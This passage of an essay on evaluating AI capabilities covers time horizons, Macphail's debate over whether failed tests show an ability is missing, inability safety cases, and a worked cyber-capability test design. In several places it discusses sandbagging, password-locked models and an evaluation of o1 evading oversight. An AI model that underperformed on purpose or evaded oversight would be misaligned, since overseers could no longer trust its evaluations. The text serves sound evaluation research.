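| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of two hours but an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Neither figure is the time the agent spends working. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

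Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

### Does human time measure difficulty for a model?

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were almost no harder for the models. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability*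 that no existing measure of AI capability has a scale on which equal increases in score represent equal increases in capability.

Even where the time a task takes people predicts a model's success on average, it is a poor guide to individual tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length determined which of these tasks it could do.

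The time a task takes people predicts AI success less well outside software. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some simple spatial reasoning problems are hard for AI, while AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly, one by METR on understanding videos and one by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of paid work.

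METR's November 2026 report included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, and METR called the newest "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. Still, a model that can complete a 27-hour programming task may fail at a much shorter task that requires good judgement.

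Results from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because the projections were converted from a different index of AI ability and each company used its own tasks. But measurement problems would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

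The human times are uncertain too. In its January 2026 update, METR had measured human times for only five of 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The people it timed also knew little about the projects beforehand, so they probably took longer than someone already working on them would. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, notes that very skilled participants can instead make a task look shorter than it would be for an average employee.

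Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter. If two people finish in four hours and two others give up after eight, METR's method records four hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that stretches all the human times equally changes every horizon but not the rate of growth. However, a safety threshold usually depends on the level a model has reached, which the statistical method also affects. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

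*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people's success rate instead of a fixed 50%. Suppose people complete only 30% of 16-hour tasks and a model completes 40%. The model does better than people, yet its 50% horizon is shorter than 16 hours. The proposal would deal with one form of anthropofabulation, since a fixed standard ignores human failures. But it relies on human success rates that METR considers doubtful, and careless or badly paid participants would make the models look better than they are.

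### Fair comparison and risk assessment

Firestone's guidelines are meant for finding out whether people and machines process information in similar ways. For that purpose, it makes sense to remove advantages unrelated to that processing. For example, AI systems that beat people at video games may see the whole map at all times and react faster than any person could. If a researcher removes these advantages and the system starts to play more like a person, the advantages probably caused its odd strategies.

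Slowing a model down to a human pace would be a mistake in a test of automated hacking, because its speed and its ability to read thousands of files without tiring are part of what makes it dangerous. The slower test might reveal something about the model's reasoning, but no attacker would slow the model down. Attackers can also give a model help that the human participants didn't have, and a test that withholds this help to keep conditions equal can miss a dangerous capability.

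A good argument for matched conditions, even in risk assessment, is that a score alone doesn't show how rare an ability is. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises with an enormous budget, and ordinary security students solve 60% in an afternoon. The model may still be dangerous because someone could run thousands of copies, but it has not given attackers a skill that was hard to find. Without a human baseline, the tester might mistake a common ability for an exceptional one. And if the model gets more help than the people, the difference between their scores partly reflects that help.

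This is a strong argument for measuring people carefully, but it doesn't follow that the model should work under human limits. The relevant comparison is between what an attacker could do with the model and without it, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift ratio. These conditions are unequal, but they match the choice an attacker faces. A tester can put both on a common scale by measuring how much each approach achieves for $1,000. METR's *Notes* describe a July 2026 survey by Tom Cunningham of measures that compare agents with people and account for spending.

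The help a model gets during testing also needs a limit, because an expert who corrects the model can supply much of the dangerous knowledge. The tester has to specify the attacker, such as a novice with a few thousand dollars or a well-funded team of specialists, and give the model only the help that this attacker could provide. A model may fail with the novice and succeed with the team, and different safeguards are needed in each case.

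### Measuring people and AI together

When the danger comes from a person using a model, testing the two together is more direct than comparing their separate scores. Hong and colleagues took this approach in a laboratory trial with novices.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a similar method for AI research. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active human time to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

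The comparison was between two models, so 1.8 is not the speed-up over working without AI. It also comes from a single task with a measurable goal, the kind of work models do best. The speed-up might be much smaller on a task that required choosing a research question.

This experiment needed equal conditions because METR could not have attributed the difference to the models if one group had been more experienced or had worked longer. A trial of biological risk likewise needs the same laboratory, time and pay for participants with and without AI. But participants with AI should be free to use it however they like, because restricting them to the other group's way of working could remove the advantage the trial is meant to measure. Such trials would not show what a model can do without human guidance, so a model that might carry out an attack by itself also needs to be tested alone.

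## When does failure show that a capability is absent?

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether failed tests can ever show that an animal lacks an ability. A researcher who removes every known obstacle to success may still have missed one. Evaluators of AI models have the same problem whenever a low score is the main reason for treating a model as safe.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

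Euan Macphail reviewed decades of learning experiments for evidence that some vertebrates are more intelligent than others. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), he argued that researchers had not shown that any difference in performance was due to intellect rather than to auxiliary factors such as perception or motivation. He preferred the hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intellect at all, and suggested that people are superior only because they have a special capacity for acquiring language. He found two other explanations unconvincing. One was that psychologists had exaggerated the role of auxiliary factors, and some of the recorded differences did reflect intellect. The other was that each species has learning mechanisms adapted to its own way of life, which would make comparisons between species meaningless.

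The hypothesis rules out both qualitative differences, where one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative differences, where both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently. Macphail did not deny that some animals do better on tests.

Macphail's hypothesis had a hostile reception. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall that two critics called it "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". A more serious objection is that no result could refute it. If a pigeon fails where a monkey succeeds, a defender can blame the pigeon's eyesight, then its hunger, then the shape of the key it pecks. M. E. Bitterman's method of systematic variation can rule out these explanations one by one, but Macphail himself accepted that there is "no finite catalogue" of them. Zentall, who is sympathetic to the hypothesis,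 concedes in *Macphail (1987) Revisited* that it may therefore be impossible to disprove.

Dismissing the hypothesis as untestable does not help a researcher who wants to say that pigeons lack an ability, because the same endless list of other possible explanations for failure applies to that claim. In practice, some of these explanations are more plausible than others. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species*, note that few people would blame a failure on a small difference in the size of the pictures, but that it is a serious objection if the apparatus keeps an animal from seeing them properly.

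### Comparing an animal with itself

In a 1987 commentary, *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, the psychologist Roger Thomas proposed a way to judge whether an animal fails a test because it lacks the ability or because the test doesn't suit it. He ranked types of learning in eight levels, from getting used to a repeated stimulus up to applying complicated logical rules. The researcher picks objects, responses and rewards that suit the species, then uses the same kinds at every level. If the animal succeeds at one level and fails at the next, its eyesight, dexterity and appetite are unlikely to be the reason. The researcher can check for tiredness by going back to the easier problem.

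Thomas gave rats 300 oddity problems with five trials each. In each problem, a rat saw three objects, two of them identical, and got a reward for choosing the odd one. On the first trial of a new problem, a rat could beat chance only if it had grasped that the odd object is always right. On the second trial, it could do so by remembering what happened on the first. The rats soon beat chance on second trials but never did on first trials. They could evidently tell the objects apart and make the response, and they evidently wanted the reward, so Thomas concluded that they had learned to solve each problem quickly without any concept of oddity.

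This is much better evidence than a plain failure, but it rules out only the obstacles that affect both tasks. A harder problem may also require more memory or longer attention. The rats lost little by choosing wrongly on the first trial, since four more followed, so they may have used it just to find the food.

Macphail would not accept schemes like Thomas's until experimenters consistently reported that certain species failed certain tasks. Thomas also pointed out that such failures may go unpublished. A journal had turned down the rat study, and both a reviewer and the editor had mentioned its negative results. If journals print successes and reject failures, species will look more alike than they are. Thomas still agreed that the existing data did not refute Macphail.

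### How much accommodation a species needs

Colombo and Scarf accept half of Macphail's hypothesis. They find no ability that one non-human vertebrate species has and another has been shown to lack, but they argue that species differ in how carefully a researcher must arrange a test before an ability appears.

Their main example is picture matching, the task that chimpanzees once passed by memorising 17 separate rules. To check whether an animal has learned the general idea, researchers switch to new pictures. Monkeys matched these correctly, but in early studies pigeons mostly did not. Later researchers varied how many times a pigeon had to peck the picture to be matched (the sample) before the alternatives appeared. Birds that pecked once or not at all failed with new pictures, while those that pecked 10 or 20 times succeeded. The extra pecking may have made the birds treat the sample as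 a separate thing to be matched.

Another laboratory then required 20 pecks, and its pigeons still failed. It had trained them with two pictures, whereas the successful study had used three. Two pictures can form only four displays, which a pigeon can memorise, but three can form 12. With three pictures and 20 pecks, pigeons did as well as monkeys that had needed only two pictures and one response. Like the monkeys, the pigeons failed when both new pictures were shapes.

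Colombo and Scarf propose that the amount of accommodation an animal needs reflects how flexible its behaviour is, and that this flexibility is the main difference in intelligence between species. Their proposal is also a reason to report how much work it took to get a success, along with the success itself. But the amount of accommodation needed also depends on who designed the original test. Pigeons may seem to need more help than monkeys partly because people find it easier to invent tasks that suit other primates.

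### Evidence from birds

Bastos and Taylor reject more of Macphail's hypothesis in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020). They point out that if auxiliary factors explained all the differences between species, distantly related animals should differ most, because their senses and habits differ most and the tests are hardest to equalise. But great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can all infer where a treat has gone after someone moves it while it is hidden in a container. Lemurs and ring doves fail, although lemurs are much more closely related to apes than parrots and crows are.

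Other tests give similar results. When an experimenter hides food under one of two cups and swaps the cups, only primates and parrots have conclusively shown that they can track the food. Cats, pigs, goats and dolphins either fail or may be using simpler strategies. Great apes and kea, a New Zealand parrot, can compare proportions to judge which of two jars of mixed objects is more likely to yield a rewarding one. Capuchin monkeys seem merely to avoid the jar with more unrewarding objects. *Arthropod Intelligence* reports that primates learn some sorting rules faster when they can attend to a single feature, but pigeons do not.

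Bastos and Taylor give more weight to a failure when the animal has passed an easy control task, which they call a baseline task. For example, several mammals can follow a treat that moves in plain view from one screen to another but fail when it moves inside a container. Bastos and Taylor take this as evidence that auxiliary factors did not cause the failure. But the baseline task has no container, so passing it does not show that an animal can ignore one, and some dogs watched the container instead of the treat.

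The convergence of apes, parrots and crows makes Macphail's hypothesis that intellect never differs between species less likely, but it cannot settle whether a particular species lacks a particular ability. New Caledonian crows, for example, did poorly on a test of self-control, but did about as well as great apes after researchers gave them practice at following human hands.

### METR and the limits of o1

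In August and September 2024, METR tested early versions of two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR had between six days and two weeks with each version. Neither model did better on METR's tasks than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR nevertheless said that, in the time it had for testing, it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the models could do.

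METR's reasons were that the models reasoned and planned well, small changes to the scaffold had improved their results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With a basic scaffold, the models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, but they were better than public models at writing code in a single attempt and at giving advice. When METR built a scaffold in which these models advised other models, the combination performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR thought that only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits. Like the failures of the pigeons that pecked only once, these failures were weak evidence of what the models could do.

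Other evaluators have qualified their results in similar ways. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' testing institutes, called their findings on a pre-release version of o1 preliminary and partial, and warned against reading them as a judgement that the model was safe to release. In a later evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, METR reported spending about one working day on elicitation for each model, and said that other scaffolds might reveal much more capability.

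With o1, METR had plenty of failures but could not trust them, whereas by 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks to show where its ability ended. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test suite was nearly saturated, with the model able to do almost everything in it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR has since added harder tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still write in the full title of their November report that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

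### What it means for a model to have a capability

To decide whether a capability is absent, evaluators need to know what it means to have it. A single success is too weak a standard, because a program that prints random words will eventually print a correct answer. Reliable success is a better standard, but a model can meet it just by memorising the answer key.

The conditional account of capability adapts an old philosophical analysis of human abilities. On this account, a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it would reliably succeed when it tried. These conditions include the prompt, the tools and the method of choosing tokens. A model is "trying" to do X if aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions.

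A simple test for this kind of trying is to change something that matters to the task and check that the answer changes, then change something that doesn't matter and check that the answer stays the same. Suppose a model is told to reply "43" to everything. It answers 18 + 25 correctly, but it also says 43 when the tester replaces 18 with 19, so it was not adding. The test is imperfect, since a sandbagging model that worked out each sum and then added one would pass it.

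The account handles refusals well. A model that refuses has not tried, so the evaluator excludes refusals and looks only at genuine attempts. If there are very few of these, the evidence is weak whatever the success rate. The account also distinguishes a model from the product built around it. If an outside filter blocked every dangerous answer, the product could not give dangerous help, but the model would still have the ability. This would matter if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter.

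Safety training is harder to classify. It often makes a model much less likely to attempt a harmful task without changing its chance of success when it does try, and unusual prompts or a little further training can bring the attempts back. On the conditional account, such a model still has the capability. But if training were so thorough that no prompt could ever get the model to try, it would seem odd to call the model capable, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One way to fix the account is to require that the model have a realistic chance of producing some output that would lead to success.

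Training a model further to elicit an ability raises another difficulty, because it changes the model's parameters. On this account the result is a new model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the old one. The evidence is strong if the extra training was tiny compared with the original, as with the single example that restored Cedar's performance in the auditing game. The amount of extra training required could also be used to measure how deeply the ability was hidden, much as Colombo and Scarf use the amount of accommodation an animal needs.

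The conditional account does not solve Macphail's problem. On this account, a capability is present if it appears under some conditions, so "the model can't do this" means that the capability appears under none, and no evaluator can try every prompt, tool and scaffold.

### What 50 failures show

Even with the conditions fixed, a failure may be due to chance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed question as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause could be a random slip, ambiguous wording or software that misread the answer. The obvious remedy is to repeat the test.

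Suppose a model attempts a task 50 times and never succeeds. Let *p* be its chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. To find the highest value of *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

A model that fails all 50 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to 5.8%. If the rate were any higher, 50 straight failures would happen less than one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit, here 6%.

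A rate of 5.8% sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. The chance that 100 attempts all fail at that rate is 0.05², or 0.25%, so the attacker would succeed at least once 99.75% of the time. The table shows how many failures it takes to give real reassurance:

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate per attempt (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
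|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. They are also less alarming when an attacker can't tell which attempt worked or gets only one try.

Occasional success is easy to overlook if people think only in terms of "can" and "can't". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, distinguishes tasks that a model has practically no chance of solving, tasks it solves reliably, and tasks in between, where results are uncertain. If a model breaks into a system one time in 50, that task belongs in the middle group.

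The bound applies only to the format tested. If the scaffold cut off part of the instructions, all 50 attempts would fail for the same reason, and the evaluator would learn little more from them than from one attempt. The same is true if the model always picks the most likely token and so produces the same answer 50 times.

Bastos and Taylor recommend Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence that an ability is absent from a shortage of data. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. If a model with the ability would succeed on 20% of attempts, ten failures reduce that probability to about 10%. If it would succeed on only 1% of attempts, the same ten failures reduce the probability to 47%.

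The calculation can also include unknown obstacles. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the format would make even a capable model fail every time. Then no number of failures in that format can reduce the probability of the ability below about 9%. Adding a second format with unrelated obstacles and the same 10% risk could reduce it to about 1%, so after enough failures in one format, testing in another is much more informative than running more trials in the first.

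### Patterns of error

*The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers rely too much on whether a subject succeeds, since different mental processes can produce the same behaviour. In signature testing, the researcher predicts the errors, biases and other patterns each process should produce, then looks for them in both successes and failures.

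Colombo and Scarf describe experiments in which monkeys and pigeons learned to select five items in a fixed order, A to E. The researchers then showed two items at a time. After choosing the first, monkeys took longer to choose the second if the list had more items in between. They were quicker to get from C to D than from B to D, as if they had to run through C on the way. Pigeons showed no such delay, which suggests that they had learned the list differently.

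The pigeons had also done badly on pairs from the middle of the list, partly because of how they were tested. When researchers mixed four trials with the pair B and C into each session of 36 ordinary trials, all four birds did very well. They knew the order, but the sudden change of task had apparently disrupted their earlier performance. Their success did not show that they represented the order as monkeys do, and a researcher who looked only at scores would have missed the difference in timing.

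Patterns of error can make a claim that a capability is absent more or less credible. Thomas's rats beat chance only on second trials, as we would expect from animals that learn quickly but have no concept of oddity. GPT-3.5's mistakes in long sums clustered at one digit, which suggests that they came from its tokenizer rather than an inability to add.

Evaluators of AI agents can look for similar patterns in transcripts, the records of what a model did. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied tests that had become too easy to separate models by score, and found that the transcripts still contained information about capability. Comparing transcripts in pairs was the most informative method. In some subjects, the useful information was in the model's reasoning and tool use, while its messages added nothing. Developers do not always release full transcripts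 of commercial models, so outside evaluators may lack the most useful parts. The study covered tests that models usually pass, so it does not show whether the method works as well on tests they usually fail.

### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, based on inability, the developer argues that the model could not cause a given harm even if it tried or someone asked it to. If this is true, the developer does not have to show that the safeguards would hold or that the model is well behaved.

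To make an inability argument, the developer has to show not only a low score but also that the harm requires the tested ability, that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it, and that, while the model is in use, attackers won't find better methods than the testers did. Macphail's problem applies to the second of these three claims. The argument is strongest when the model fails an easy version of a task the harm requires, even with generous help, but passes a baseline task in the same format.

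In 2024, OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk of its o1 models "Low" based on their failures in hacking tests. It gave the models a set of hacking tools and 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred capture-the-flag exercises. O1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school exercises, none of the college ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. OpenAI judged that the models did not advance real-world hacking enough for a higher rating.

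Such results can be fragile. Those scores came from a near-final version, and the final one solved 43.0% of the high-school exercises and 7.3% of the professional ones. On any single exercise, 12 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 22% per attempt. The models also did better on professional exercises than on college ones, partly because the professional set was larger and more varied and partly because the models found shortcuts the designers had not foreseen. Levels of difficulty designed for people may therefore not suit a model, and a model that fails at one level may still succeed at a higher one. The rating may still be right, since the scores were low and OpenAI had tried several elicitation methods.

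In the same document, Apollo Research gave a more guarded judgement after testing whether the models would evade oversight to achieve a goal. Its team believed that o1-preview could not do this well enough to cause a catastrophe, but called the belief subjective and said that existing tests were not designed to rule out that possibility.

### The burden of proof

If absence can't be proved, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that when research on animal minds will guide policy, the standard should depend on the moral consequences of being wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Birch thinks a welfare scientist should accept that a species has a mental state, for the purposes of a given policy, if accepting it has better expected results for welfare. The scientist can act on this claim without being convinced that it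 is true.

The same reasoning gives a rule for dangerous capabilities. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, *M* the harm from missing it and *A* the harm from a false alarm. It is better to treat the model as dangerous when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *M*). If missing the capability would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. In the earlier example, unlimited failures in one format left a probability of 9%, so the model would still need safeguards. Failures in two unrelated formats reduced the probability to 1%, which would be low enough to do without safeguards.

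OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability. But a developer that required certainty before relaxing any safeguard would never relax one, so the threshold has to be one that good evidence can meet.

Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss object to calling the denial of animal minds the "null hypothesis", as if it were true until someone refuted it. In statistics, the design of an experiment justifies treating the null hypothesis this way, but elsewhere a default assumption needs its own justification. This applies equally to Macphail's claim that species do not differ and to a developer's assumption that a model lacks an ability until a test reveals it.

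Birch proposed that one credible sign of sentience, the capacity to feel, in one animal species should be enough to protect the whole order to which it belongs, such as all octopuses. Michael Woodruff considers this standard too weak and wants many independent signs. Rachael Brown considers it too strong, because it would exclude animals with several weak signs that agree but no single convincing one. Dangerous-capability evaluations can produce the kind of evidence that concerns Brown, as when a model never completes an attack but gets most of the way by several different routes. A rule that counted only completed attacks would not distinguish this model from one that never got started.

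## How would one design a species-fair test of a dangerous capability?

The following example of how an evaluator might use these methods is invented, except for material credited to a named source. A team wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in unfamiliar software. The team starts with 50 exercises written for security trainees. In each one, the subject gets a small program with one known flaw and has to report where the flaw is and what problems it could cause.

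### State the ability and the threat

The team first writes down the ability it wants to measure, which is finding a real flaw in a program the model has not seen before and explaining it well enough for a specialist to confirm it. Turning a flaw into a working attack is a different ability, so the team lists it as outside the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends defining the ability and its limits before choosing any tasks. Without a written definition, the team might later accept or reject a vague answer depending on the result it hoped for.

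The team also has to decide who the attacker is. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. The team assumes the attacker is a small criminal group with one competent programmer, a copy of the model that does not refuse, and $1,000 to spend on searching 100 programs. The test should therefore run without safeguards, with about $10 to spend per program and no hints from leading experts.

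Finally, the team and the developer agree to accept lighter safeguards only if the whole 95% interval for the success rate lies below 15%. With 50 tasks, that means the model may solve no more than two.

### List what the exercise assumes about people

The exercises were meant for trainees, who bring many things to a task that nobody thinks to mention. The team lists them and plans a check for each:

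| What the exercise assumes about a person | How a model may differ | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole brief | The scaffold may cut off the end | Ask the model to repeat the last instruction |
| Is willing to take part | It may refuse because the request sounds harmful | Count refusals separately, and use a version trained not to refuse |
| Can open, search and run files | The commands may not suit it | Set an easy task for each tool |
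| Remembers what they have tried | The record may outgrow the context window | Read the transcripts for repeated work |
| Has an afternoon and uses it | It may run out of tokens or stop early | Vary the token budget |
| Has never seen the program | It may have memorised the program in training | Write new programs |
| Admits to finding nothing | It may name a flaw anyway | Include flawless programs |

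The first five differences could hide an ability, while memorised programs and invented flaws could make the model look more capable than it is. The list will never be complete, for the reason Macphail gave about animals, but writing an assumption down makes it much easier to check.

### Run easy tasks

Next, the model gets five easy tasks in the same format as the real ones. It has to repeat the last line of its brief, open a named file, run a program and report the output, recall something from much earlier in the session, and point out a flaw that a comment in the program describes. Any subject that is paying attention and can use the tools should pass all five.

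The model fails two of the easy tasks. It can't repeat the last line because the scaffold has cut that line off, and it declines to point out the flaw because the request sounds like hacking. At least one easy task has to sound like security work to reveal this kind of refusal. METR (2024) lists poor results on relatively easy tasks as a sign that something may be wrong with the elicitation.

The team should also check that its copy of the model is working properly, much as an animal researcher would check that a rat isn't ill. NAAIMES warns that a hosting company may serve a model in a degraded state, for example with its parameters stored less precisely or with the wrong settings. To catch this, the team can compare a few early results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigate any large gap.

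### Change one thing at a time

In the original format, the model finds the flaw in 5 of the 50 programs, or 10%. The team repairs the brief and reruns the exercises, then reruns them again with a version of the model that does not refuse. After both changes, the model finds the flaw in 12 programs, or 24%. The team then raises the token budget from 5 million to 50 million per program, and the model finds the flaw in 20, or 40%.

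The team leaves each repair in place while it tests the next change. For example, a larger budget can't help a model whose instructions were cut off. If the team had raised the budget first and seen no gain, it might have wrongly concluded that the budget didn't matter.

The rise from 5 to 12 supports the claim that the cut-off brief and the refusals caused some of the failures, but how strongly depends on which programs the model solved. If it solved seven new ones and still solved the original five, luck would produce a change that one-sided less than 2% of the time. If it solved nine new ones but failed two of the original five, the total would also be 12, but luck would produce a change that one-sided about 6.5% of the time. So the team records the result for every program as well as the totals.

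None of these scores shows how well the model would do on unfamiliar software, because the team has adjusted its method to suit these 50 programs and some of them may have been in the model's training data. The team needs separate tasks for the final test.

NAAIMES suggests using two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 100 tasks, that might leave 25 for the final score. If the model solved 7 of those 25, the 95% interval would run from about 14% to 48%, which is too wide to be very useful. The guide treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks usually matters more, so the team decides to write 50 new ones.

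### Decide when to stop eliciting

An evaluator can always try another prompt, so METR's guidelines offer a rule for when to stop work on the development tasks. The evaluator first reads the failed attempts and fixes every failure that METR would class as spurious. The evaluator may then stop after dealing with all the major causes of failure, or after dealing with the five most important if new ones keep appearing. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to do much better. Ideally, another team would later test that declaration by trying to do so.

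The test needs a rule for setting the token budget, because the success rate may still be rising when the budget runs out. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes work on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which a larger budget no longer lets the model reach harder tasks. But that budget may be larger than any team can afford. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance on two simulated networks rose by a similar amount each time the institute multiplied the computation by the same factor, and it saw no plateau.

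Another way to choose a budget is by cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The security company Irregular proposed this measure and tested it with AISI in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. On difficult tasks, the cost per success is high for small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to hopeless attempts. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget at which it is lowest.

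That is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it can lead to too small a budget when testing a dangerous ability. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so suppose the imaginary team pays $10 per run at that limit and $1 at 5 million. With the smaller budget, it spends $50 and gets 12 successes, at about $4 each. With the larger one, it spends $500 and gets 20, at $25 each. If the team chose the budget with the lowest cost per success, it would use the smaller one and miss eight flaws that an attacker could find for about $56 each in extra spending.

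It is better to base the token limit on the threat. The hypothetical criminals can spend $10 per program, so the team stops at 50 million tokens. It also reports the scores at smaller budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, and warns that an attacker with more money might do better.

### Freeze the method

Before writing the final score sheet, the team fixes the model version, prompt, scaffold, token limit, number of attempts and scoring rules. It stores a record of these choices where no one on the team can secretly change it. Researchers call this pre-registration, and medical regulators in most countries require something similar for drug trials.

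Freezing the method helps keep evaluators from tuning it until they get the answer they want. Reporting only the best of several results would inflate the score, as with the best-of-three scores in CheeseBench. If ten prompts each had a true success rate of 28% and were each tested on 50 tasks, with luck affecting them independently, the highest score would average about 38%.

A developer that wants a low score can also get one through tuning, by giving up early or keeping a clumsy prompt. Fixing the method before the test doesn't prevent this, because the team may have fixed a bad one. The team should therefore register its stopping rule before tuning begins and its final method before anyone runs the new tasks. It should also log every setting it tried and its reasons for rejecting any, so that an outsider can check whether it stopped tuning once it got the score it wanted.

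### Run unseen tasks and controls

Specialists now write 50 new programs, each with one flaw, and keep them off the internet so the model can't have memorised them. With the frozen method, the model finds the flaw in 14, or 28%. True success rates from roughly 17% to 42% (the 95% interval) fit this result reasonably well, if the 50 programs are like a random sample of the software the team cares about.

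Running each program five times would reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts, but there would still be only 50 programs. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, described statistical models that estimate accuracy on questions beyond those in a test and separate the sources of variation, such as question difficulty. But even a good statistical model can't show whether small training programs resemble commercial software.

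The team also needs to know how often the model reports flaws that aren't there. It repairs the flaw in each of the 50 new programs and gives the model the repaired versions in separate sessions. The prompt is the same for both sets and says that a program may or may not contain a flaw. Suppose the model reports a flaw in 10 of the 50 repaired programs. A specialist has to check each report, since the model may have found a real flaw that the authors missed. Suppose the specialist finds that all ten are false alarms.

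False alarms affect how useful the model would be to the criminals. If 10 of their 100 programs contain a flaw, the model will find about three of the flaws and raise about 18 false alarms on the other 90 programs. Their one programmer would have to check about 21 reports. This is a minor nuisance if each report takes an hour, but if each takes a week, the programmer would spend more than four months on false alarms.

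Two more controls are worth running. Trying the original format on the new programs would show whether the repairs help beyond the tasks used to develop them. The team can also put a password-locked model through the whole procedure, as METR suggests. If the locked model still scores far below its known ability at the end, the procedure could miss the same kind of sandbagging in the model under test.

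Evaluators also need a rule for suspicious successes, because a developer could otherwise dismiss inconvenient ones as flukes. METR recommends changing and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task find that it has become significantly easier.

### Report the result

The results support different claims:

| Run | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Original format | 5 of 50 (10%) | How the model does with a faulty brief, refusals and a small budget |
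| Brief and refusals repaired | 12 of 50 (24%) | Some of the original failures had nothing to do with finding flaws |
| Larger budget | 20 of 50 (40%) | Some of the remaining failures came from the token limit |
| Frozen method, new programs | 14 of 50 (28%) | How often the model finds flaws in unfamiliar programs of this kind |
| Frozen method, flawless programs | 10 false alarms in 50 (20%) | How much checking a user would have to do |

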